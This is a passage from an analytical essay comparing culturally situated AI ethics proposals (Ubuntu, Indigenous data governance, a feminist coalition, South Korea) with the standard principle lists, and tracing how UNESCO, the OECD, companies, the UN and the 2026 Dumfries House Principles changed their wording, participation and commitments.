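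The feminist case overlaps with both sides of the dispute about culture. Like Indigenous groups, the coalition objects to "digital colonialism" and wants collective control over data. But it also wants binding protections for women everywhere, and AUDRi (2023) explicitly asks for a universal approach to digital rights. The coalition wants the UN to build on the OECD principles instead of discarding them.

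It even praises the Belmont Report, a 1970s American document on research ethics, for starting from values and including community representatives. Tom Beauchamp helped draft that report, and its principles closely resemble the medical ones that Piedra thinks made AI ethics too American. So people who object to digital colonialism don't all reject the same sources.

The coalition presented its principles in Geneva that July, according to APC's *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026). This does not mean that governments adopted them. A commentary from the Geneva Graduate Institute noted that gender appeared on the UN dialogue's main stage mostly as statistics.

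### South Korea's national principles

On 24 August 2026 South Korea's government announced national AI ethics principles for developers, companies, users, public agencies and civil society. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* that they have three core values: human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity. Under these are seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency.

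All seven would fit into the European guidelines. The additions have precedents too, since the European expert group already asked for "societal and environmental well-being" and the OECD for sustainable development. The Korean government has mainly given these goals a higher rank. They are one of seven requirements in the European guidelines, while in Korea they rank above the others and guide how people interpret them.

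That could matter when principles conflict. A video app might find that false but exciting clips keep people watching. The company could meet several of the seven principles by explaining its recommendations, protecting viewers' data and treating creators equally. The common good would still be a reason to change the recommendations, because under Korea's version, AI should promote social trust beyond individual interests. But a government could also cite the common good to justify watching its citizens, the kind of excuse Wong worries about.

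Korea's account of dignity is that people are ends in themselves, which is Kant's best-known idea about how to treat people. Lee mentions no Confucian or other Korean source for the principles. If Táíwò is right that people can make ideas from elsewhere their own, including Kant's idea doesn't make the principles any less Korean. But local authorship did not produce a recognisably local philosophy in this case.

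The government plans to add case studies and checklists for individual sectors. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI policy at Gachon University, told Lee that this detailed work matters more than the declaration, because ethical problems differ between services and industries. His argument supports values set by context, but by context he means a setting such as a hospital or a bank rather than Korean culture.

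### Different content or a different owner

The table compares these proposals with the standard list. The Indigenous column combines CARE, Te Hiku's licence and the demands of Miole and Park.

| Standard list | Ubuntu | Indigenous data governance | Feminist coalition | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "Design publicity" and openness within the group | Communities know who holds, interprets and profits from data | Transparency rules and independent oversight | Disclosure of AI use, its limits and decision criteria |
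| Fairness | Solidarity and sharing | Benefits return to the community | Gender equality, assessed before and after release | Fairness and inclusiveness |
| Avoiding harm | Includes harm to community trust | Includes harm to land and culture | Safety by design, and pauses for risky systems | Safety and reliability |
| Accountability | Lasting relationships with people affected | Communities can refuse | Binding duties on those who deploy AI | Responsibility divided among those involved |
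| Privacy | Collective oversight, and in some versions openness before privacy | Collective as well as individual consent | Collective rights and consent beyond a click | Use only for stated purposes |
| Human oversight | Community involved throughout | Indigenous people on governing bodies | Human oversight of high-risk decisions | People can intervene |
| Main addition | Personhood through relationships | A people's authority over its data | Workers and supply chains | Common good and sustainability placed first |

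Every standard principle has some counterpart in each column. But sorting proposals under the standard headings makes them look more alike than they are, as it did when Morley and colleagues sorted the Beijing principles. For example, "Communities can refuse" is in the accountability row because no other row fits it better, but it demands more than most guidelines do under that heading.

In South Korea, local authorship mostly changed how the principles were ranked and who owned them. The same is true of Egypt's 2023 charter, which Yilma describes as offering "Egypt's interpretation" of international guidelines. Its five principles are human-centredness, accountability, fairness, transparency and explainability, and safety and security, and he finds nothing distinctively Egyptian in them.

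The Indigenous proposals differ more in content because they give rights to a group as well as to its members. Under these proposals, the conservation group could not use the rangers' records if the rangers' people refused, even if every ranger consented. The feminist coalition and some Ubuntu scholars also want collective rights over data, so these rights are the clearest candidate for something the standard list leaves out.

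One explanation is that governments already have this kind of power. South Korea can pass a law about data in South Korea, so it doesn't need to claim that authority in its principles. A Māori broadcaster or a First Nation often can't, so it has to ask for authority first. If this explanation is right, the difference has as much to do with power as with culture.

These few cases can't show how often local authors would reach different conclusions. People who write alternative principles are usually dissatisfied with the existing ones, so their proposals probably differ from the standard list more than a typical local author's would.

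### "African" and "Indigenous" as labels

Principles written to stop one culture from speaking for everyone can still let one region speak for a whole continent. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) describes Ubuntu as representing "moral beliefs that define the African way of life". But Yilma points out that Africa has 55 diverse countries. Even Ubuntu's supporters generally accept that it belongs mainly to southern Africa, so a Moroccan or an Ethiopian may have no particular connection to it.

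Goffi, in *Teaching Ethics Applied to AI from a Cultural Standpoint*, counts about 3,000 tribes and 1,500 to 2,000 languages in Africa. He writes that a single voice for the whole continent is as open to dispute as the universalism he attributes to the West. He still hopes Africa will find a common position, and is encouraged that the European Union reached one despite internal disagreements.

The same problem is larger for the label "Indigenous". Miole and Park cite a UN figure of more than 476 million Indigenous people in thousands of communities. They warn that AI can reduce this variety to a few stereotypes, such as pictures of people in feathered headpieces. A code of "Indigenous values" could do the same if a developer in California relied on it instead of talking to Indigenous people.

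Ruster says that no single Indigenous perspective exists and offers her examples only as illustrations. Yilma thinks "African AI ethics" should mean a plural set of values with room for differences. He also discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that an idea can be more or less African, depending on how prominent it has been in sub-Saharan thought. On that view, Ubuntu can count as African without being universal in Africa, but its supporters can't assume that any particular African holds it.

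A broad label does less damage when it describes a right than when it describes a belief. A Māori tribe and a Cree nation can both claim authority over their data under CARE and then make opposite decisions about a speech project, without either having to accept the other's view of language, ancestors or land. A developer who relies on a generalisation such as "Africans put the community first" assumes what people think before anyone has asked them.

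The objection that "African values" is too crude a category applies equally to "Western values". Yilma treats the OECD's principles as the model of Western AI ethics, and Amugongo and colleagues contrast communal African societies with individualistic and competitive Western ones. Both accounts leave out many Western socialists, Catholics and trade unionists.

### Codes that bind someone

Most of these documents state what their authors want but are not binding. Choi says South Korea's principles carry no sanctions. The Ubuntu proposals are academic work, and the Indigenous Protocol paper offers guidance. The feminist coalition calls for binding rules because it thinks voluntary commitments have failed to protect women, but its own principles are recommendations to governments. CARE is voluntary too, though an archive or research funder can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

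Te Hiku's licence is different because anyone who wants the recordings has to accept its terms. Te Hiku can enforce those terms only if it notices a breach and can pay for lawyers. The terms also don't cover Māori speech that someone finds elsewhere. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system it had trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Whisper can transcribe Māori. People at Te Hiku objected, but OpenAI hadn't needed their recordings, so it never had to accept their licence.

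A licence therefore works best for people who hold something that a company needs and can't easily get elsewhere. The woman whose husband reads her messages has nothing to license. The welfare agency may choose to listen to her, but she needs a law to make it do so.

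## What governments, standards bodies and companies changed

Critics of the standard list also wanted the governments, companies and standards bodies behind it to change what they do. Many of those bodies have changed something. But a new phrase in a preamble is a much smaller achievement than a chatbot that works well in Wolof, so I sort the changes into four levels:

- wording, when a document begins to mention cultural diversity, local context or Indigenous knowledge
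- seats at the table, when people who had no say join those who draft or decide
- duties and money, when someone has to act differently or pays for something new
- the behaviour of systems, when AI treats the people who use it differently

A ministry can quickly write that it respects all cultures, but building a Wolof chatbot requires funding and years of data collection.

A change at any level may also have nothing to do with the critics. Google already acknowledged in its 2018 AI principles that the line between fair and unfair bias "differs across cultures and societies", two years before Birhane published her paper on algorithmic colonisation. A similar phrase in a later document therefore doesn't prove that its drafters had listened to her. Better evidence would be a drafting record, a remedy that follows a specific complaint, or an official's explanation of why the text changed.

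### New words in old documents

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* goes further than other global texts in addressing cultural diversity. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. Most of its ten principles are standard, such as privacy, transparency, fairness and human oversight. It places four values above these principles, including "ensuring diversity and inclusiveness". In a chapter on culture, UNESCO encourages governments to use AI to preserve endangered and Indigenous languages, and to examine how voice assistants and automatic translation affect the nuances of human speech.

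The drafting history suggests that non-Western ideas had some influence. In a draft from September 2020, another of the four values was "living in harmony and peace". The draft described every human as part of a greater whole that is diminished when others are diminished, in terms very close to those Archbishop Desmond Tutu used to explain Ubuntu. A South African philosopher, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, chaired the 24 experts who prepared the draft. After governments negotiated over it, the value became "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies", and the text now describes the greater whole as thriving when its parts do. This version kept the idea that people belong to one another but dropped "harmony" from the heading. None of this shows that anyone on the committee was answering the published critiques, and a simpler explanation is that people from more places took part.

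The OECD's May 2024 revision, if anything, went the other way. The OECD explained it mainly as a response to general-purpose and generative AI. The additions concern misinformation, environmental sustainability, and ways to override, repair or shut down a system that causes harm. The 2019 text listed "dignity and autonomy" among the values developers should respect, and the 2024 text changed "autonomy" to "autonomy of individuals". This may be only a clarification, but it is hardly a concession to Piedra, who complains that the list starts from the isolated individual.

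The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which its member governments endorsed in July 2024, describes itself as centred on Africa and focused on development. Its guiding principles include "local first" alongside familiar ones such as human dignity, inclusion and transparency. It deals mostly with what AI should be used for, including farming, health and education, and much less with whether fairness means something different in Africa. African governments endorsed the strategy for themselves, so it doesn't show that those who wrote the standard principles conceded anything to their critics.

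Companies have changed their wording too. In the rules it published for its Claude models in 2023, Anthropic included some instructions to prefer answers that a non-Western audience would be least likely to find offensive. The company said it wanted to include perspectives beyond those of Western, rich or industrialised cultures. This is unusually direct evidence of its motive, but it doesn't show whether the company was responding to criticism, or whose. A much longer version from January 2026 includes pluralism among the values it describes.

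OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. It found that the participants largely agreed with the rules, and it changed some passages where they didn't. As in Anthropic's earlier experiment with rules from the American public, the company decided which suggestions to accept.

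| Document | Earlier wording | Later wording | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation | 2020 draft: "living in harmony and peace" | 2021: "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" | Negotiation between governments |
| OECD principles | 2019: "dignity and autonomy" | 2024: "autonomy of individuals" | Part of an update for generative AI |
| African strategy | 2021 blueprint: no trace of Ubuntu | 2024: "local first" | African governments' own priorities |
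| Anthropic's rules for Claude | 2023: avoid offending non-Western audiences | 2026: pluralism as a value | In 2023, a stated wish to look beyond Western culture |
| Google's AI principles | 2018: respect for "cultural, social, and legal norms" where it operates | 2025: no such phrase | Part of a wider rewrite |

Google removed its references to culture and its pledge on weapons in the same revision.

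### Common questions, local answers

UNESCO published a readiness assessment in 2023 to follow up on its recommendation. A national team answers many questions about its country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technology. UNESCO uses the answers to suggest what the government should do next. Chile finished one of the first assessments and updated its national AI policy in 2024, partly in response.

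In Chile, at least, a document seems to have changed what a government did. Goffi could still cite the case as an example of a single standard spreading, because the document was global and the national team had to answer UNESCO's questions. I think that would be unfair, since Chile had voted for the recommendation and asked for the assessment, and its own officials and experts supplied the answers. Still, any question that nobody at UNESCO thought of would be missing from every country's assessment.

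The *Global Index on Responsible AI* fits less easily with the argument about Western control. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African organisation, published the first edition in June 2024. Researchers in 138 countries and territories collected evidence on 19 topics, including cultural and linguistic diversity. For each topic they looked for government policies, government action, and work by companies, universities and campaigners.

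The Netherlands came first, perhaps because it protects people well, or perhaps because a rich state produces more of the policies and programmes that an index can measure. The people who built this index had themselves been ranked by outsiders, and they still chose to create a common measure of their own, so they evidently did not object to comparison itself.

The international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, leaves more room for local differences. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023, and auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. The organisation has to work out which outside circumstances matter to its use of AI, and the standard's examples include culture, traditions, values and norms. It also has to assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and societies.

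This comes close to standardising the procedure and leaving the answer open. But it lets the organisation decide whose culture is relevant. In the invented case of the 3,000 speakers, the software company could record that it had considered local traditions and then go ahead without the council's agreement.

The mention of culture also does not show that standard-setters listened to critics of AI ethics. ISO's general guidance on risk management already included social and cultural factors in 2018, so the committee may have been following earlier standards.

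### Who gets a seat

The clearest example of a complaint leading to a remedy comes from the United Nations. In September 2024 an advisory body to the Secretary-General published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which compared seven prominent international AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries, all members of the G7 group of rich democracies, had taken part in every initiative, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none.

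The advisory body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. World leaders agreed to both that month, and the General Assembly set them up in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Governments created these new seats after people complained about who was missing and someone counted the absentees. But the complaint was about participation, and a country can take part while agreeing with every principle.

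The first dialogue ended in Geneva on 7 July 2026. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the UN's envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, told participants that AI is too consequential for a few people to shape. The scientific panel presented a report it had completed in three months. Participants asked for a move from abstract ethics to implementation, which is the opposite direction from reopening the list of principles.

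Some groups outside government wanted more. A few days earlier, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) had called for an approach to AI led by the Global South. It still used the universal language of rights, basing this approach on human rights, development based on rights, respect for the planet's limits, and justice between generations.

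A seat also helps a country less if it can't check what others tell it. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026), a longer Chinese account of the meeting, reports remarks by Song Haitao, a member of the scientific panel who heads an AI institute in Shanghai. Song told the meeting that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity to assess AI, audit its safety and set standards. He thought the rise of AI agents had widened the gap, and he recommended open-source AI as a way for countries to build systems that suit local needs. He also praised China's work in training developing countries.

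Song is probably right about the gap, but China has an interest in filling it. A ministry that depends on Chinese engineers to audit its AI may not be much freer than one that depends on American engineers. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) refers to the rivalry around such meetings. Smaller states now have seats at them, but may find that the US and China do most of the talking.

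The dialogue can't pass binding rules. Its second meeting is due in New York in May 2027.

### Duties, money and the systems themselves

Few of these documents are binding. UNESCO's recommendation, the OECD principles, the African strategy, the CARE principles and South Korea's principles are all voluntary.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data behind a high-risk system to take account of the setting in which people will use it. The Commission's 2021 proposal mentioned the "geographical, behavioural or functional setting", and the final law of 2024 added "contextual". A company that trained a hiring tool on applicants in Finland would have to consider whether the data suited Greece if the tool was meant for use there.

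This duty is real progress in taking context into account, but only for people in Europe. It comes from product safety law and applies to systems on the European market, so it gives a clinic in Accra no rights. It may also take effect later than planned, since the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

Governments find it harder to raise money than to issue principles. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments announced a plan for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, drawn from public, private and philanthropic sources. If the money is raised, the fund could do more for local control than any number of principles. Singapore's government made a smaller but firmer commitment in December 2023, when it announced S$70 million for language models designed for the languages and context of Southeast Asia.

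Singapore's programme directly targets how AI systems behave, the area with the least evidence of change. Daryani and colleagues found that recent models describe a named country's values fairly well, but their study does not connect this to UNESCO, the OECD or any decolonial critique. Larger models trained on more text in more languages would be enough to explain the result.

To show that a principle had changed a system, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model trained with and without that principle. Anthropic's experiment with public input came close to this, but the input came only from Americans.

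### The retreat since 2025

While some bodies were adding references to diversity, Google dropped commitments when it replaced its AI principles on 4 February 2025. The old version listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The new version has no such list. In a blog post explaining the change, senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead its development.

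A week later, about 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal enough with national security.

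There are several reasons to doubt that these changes are a victory for critics who see the standard list as an instrument of Western power. Those critics might welcome the changes, since other countries should have more room for their own principles if Google stops promoting its principles and Washington stops signing declarations.

The critics mostly wanted stronger protections, or ones that other people had helped to write. Birhane asked for safeguards on privacy and rights. A pledge against abusive surveillance matters most to people whose own laws protect them least, such as the Kenyans and Nigerians on whom Cambridge Analytica tested its tools. When the pledge is dropped, they lose that protection, again without being consulted.

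Some of the commitments that disappeared also addressed the critics' concerns. In its old principles, Google promised to respect the cultural norms of the countries where it operates. The Paris statement called for narrowing digital divides and mentioned linguistic diversity. Two rich countries did not sign it, but India, which had refused to join the Osaka Track in 2019, did.

AI still reflects someone's values after a retreat from shared principles. Somebody still decides what a model will refuse to do, and fewer public commitments make that person less accountable. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order governs federal purchasing, but if a company built one model for all its customers, users in Jakarta could also get a system adjusted in response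 to an American political dispute.

Retreat from the standard principles could help the critics, because a Kenyan regulator who wants a rule based on Ubuntu might meet less resistance if no one insists on the OECD's headings. But that regulator was already legally free to write one. Regulators in small markets tend to lack leverage over foreign companies, and a company that has abandoned its own principles is unlikely to be more willing to adopt Kenya's.

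### "Colonisation by data" at the General Assembly

In September 2026 the prime minister of the Bahamas, Philip Davis, told the UN General Assembly, "This is colonisation by data. It does not arrive with ships and flags." IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026) reports that he described data as the world economy's newest raw material and argued that platforms could collect information from developing societies and return a picture of them shaped by outsiders.

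The other leaders in the report raised related concerns. The vice-president of the Maldives asked for every country to have a voice in the global rules. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, wanted technology transfer, training and affordable access, so that the digital divide doesn't become an AI divide. Saint Lucia's prime minister, Philip J. Pierre, warned that a few corporations and powerful states could control the systems everyone else relies on. Guyana's president said technology must not become a privilege of the few.

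Tonga asked for control over its national data. It also objected to companies using the Pacific's data, biodiversity and traditional knowledge while giving little back to the islands. Te Hiku Media demands something similar in its licence. But in Tonga's case a government is speaking for the whole country, and a village might also want protection from that government.

In this account of nine speeches, nobody objected to any of the standard principles, such as transparency, fairness and accountability. The leaders talked about who owns the data, who can afford the technology and who writes the rules. Some wanted more shared rules. Bangladesh urged the UN to adopt an effective policy framework, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for common safeguards and a shared system for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

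IANS lists protection for national languages and cultures among the demands, and Davis's remark about identity is partly a complaint about values. But his remark concerns what platforms do with a society's information, which new principles might not change. Reporters also pick the most quotable lines from long speeches, and governments have their own reasons to stress ownership, since they would often gain control. An artist in Nassau, for example, might care more about how a chatbot portrays Bahamians than about who hosts the data.

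Earlier that month Davis had told small island states that they were paying a "sovereignty discount" in the digital economy, and had urged them to agree on a common position on data, telecommunications and regulation, according to The Tribune's *Small islands paying “sovereignty discount” in digital economy, says PM* (2026). In November he had asked Commonwealth leaders to protect their digital sovereignty together and to share technology, according to The Tribune's *PM Davis* (2026). His remedy was for countries to bargain together. Thirty islands might be able to make a large technology company negotiate, which a single island of a few hundred thousand people can't do.

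### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026, ten weeks after Davis's speech, King Charles III, Davis's head of state, hosted the launch of a new common list, the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence, at a Buckingham Palace reception for the people who had worked on it. Charles is king of the Bahamas and Saint Lucia as well as the United Kingdom.

The work began on 17 September at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of the King's charity. ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026) reports that the guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sarah Friar of OpenAI and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and that the palace also expected someone from Anthropic. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks with participants.

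It is less clear who has committed to the Dumfries House Principles. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes the companies as having put their names to them. The announcement, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), lists no signatories. It names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as companies whose people took part, along with unnamed figures from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy. In it, George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, welcomes the principles. Companies helped write the principles and some have praised them, but that is a weaker commitment than signing them.

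Much of the content is familiar. Some of the ten headings call for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, accountable power, human accountability where the stakes are highest, and caution with the most advanced systems. Fairness appears as a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. Other headings cover the environment, fulfilling work, education and AI in the physical world, and one describes AI as an essential engine of human progress. Privacy, which is on almost every other list, has no heading of its own.

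Critics of the standard list could agree with much of this. Sharing benefits and burdens is closer to what Birhane and the islands' leaders want than a test of error rates is. Each principle comes with practical implications. According to Thesis9, one is that a person should hear appeals when AI has played a part in the most serious decisions, such as those about health or justice. That would help the Indian welfare claimant who doesn't know whom to ask. The drafters also warn against building data centres without involving the people who live nearby.

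But the procedure was almost exactly the one that critics have complained about since 2020. A small group met at a country house and agreed on the text in private within eleven weeks. All the guests whom ABC News names came from American or British companies or the British government. UNESCO's experts published a draft, held consultations in several regions and then handed the text to governments from around the world. The unnamed participants at Ditchley may have been more varied, and the foundation has brought Chinese participants into an AI discussion before, but outsiders have no way to check.

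None of the ten headings mentions culture. The closest reference comes from the King's charity, where D'Cruz (2026) writes in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* that the principles recognise the importance of drawing on knowledge from different communities and cultures. Hassabis praised the initiative for asking about "the values we want to live by" (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026), though Davis might ask who "we" are.

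The word "harmony", which UNESCO's negotiators removed from a heading, has made a small comeback through King Charles III, who has long promoted the idea. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that he considers it relevant to AI because innovation depends on wider systems. Readers tend to treat harmony as an Asian value when a Chinese or Japanese author writes about it, but apparently as a general truth when an English king does.

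The same report quotes Andrew Rogoyski, of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI, who says Britain can host such meetings partly because Buckingham Palace attracts guests and partly because Britain is outside the contest between the United States and China. He may well be right, but these advantages are probably not enough on their own, since Tonga also has a king and is outside that contest, yet is less likely to attract the head of Nvidia.

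None of this makes the principles an imposition, because they create no laws or penalties. The Ditchley Foundation describes them as values and limits that people might use to judge their choices, not as a system of regulation. Some people in rich countries object to them because they are voluntary. According to Thesis9, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed them but told the BBC that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. Saint Lucia made much the same complaint about power.

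It would be different if the list gained authority over people who had no part in it. In 2019 the G20 took only weeks to adopt principles drawn from the OECD's. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to push for international "guardrails" on AI. Thesis9 describes this as separate from the King's initiative, but officials who needed a draft could use the list. African governments would this time have a seat of their own in the leaders' discussion, because the African Union joined the G20 in 2023, but the Bahamas, Saint Lucia and Tonga would not have one.
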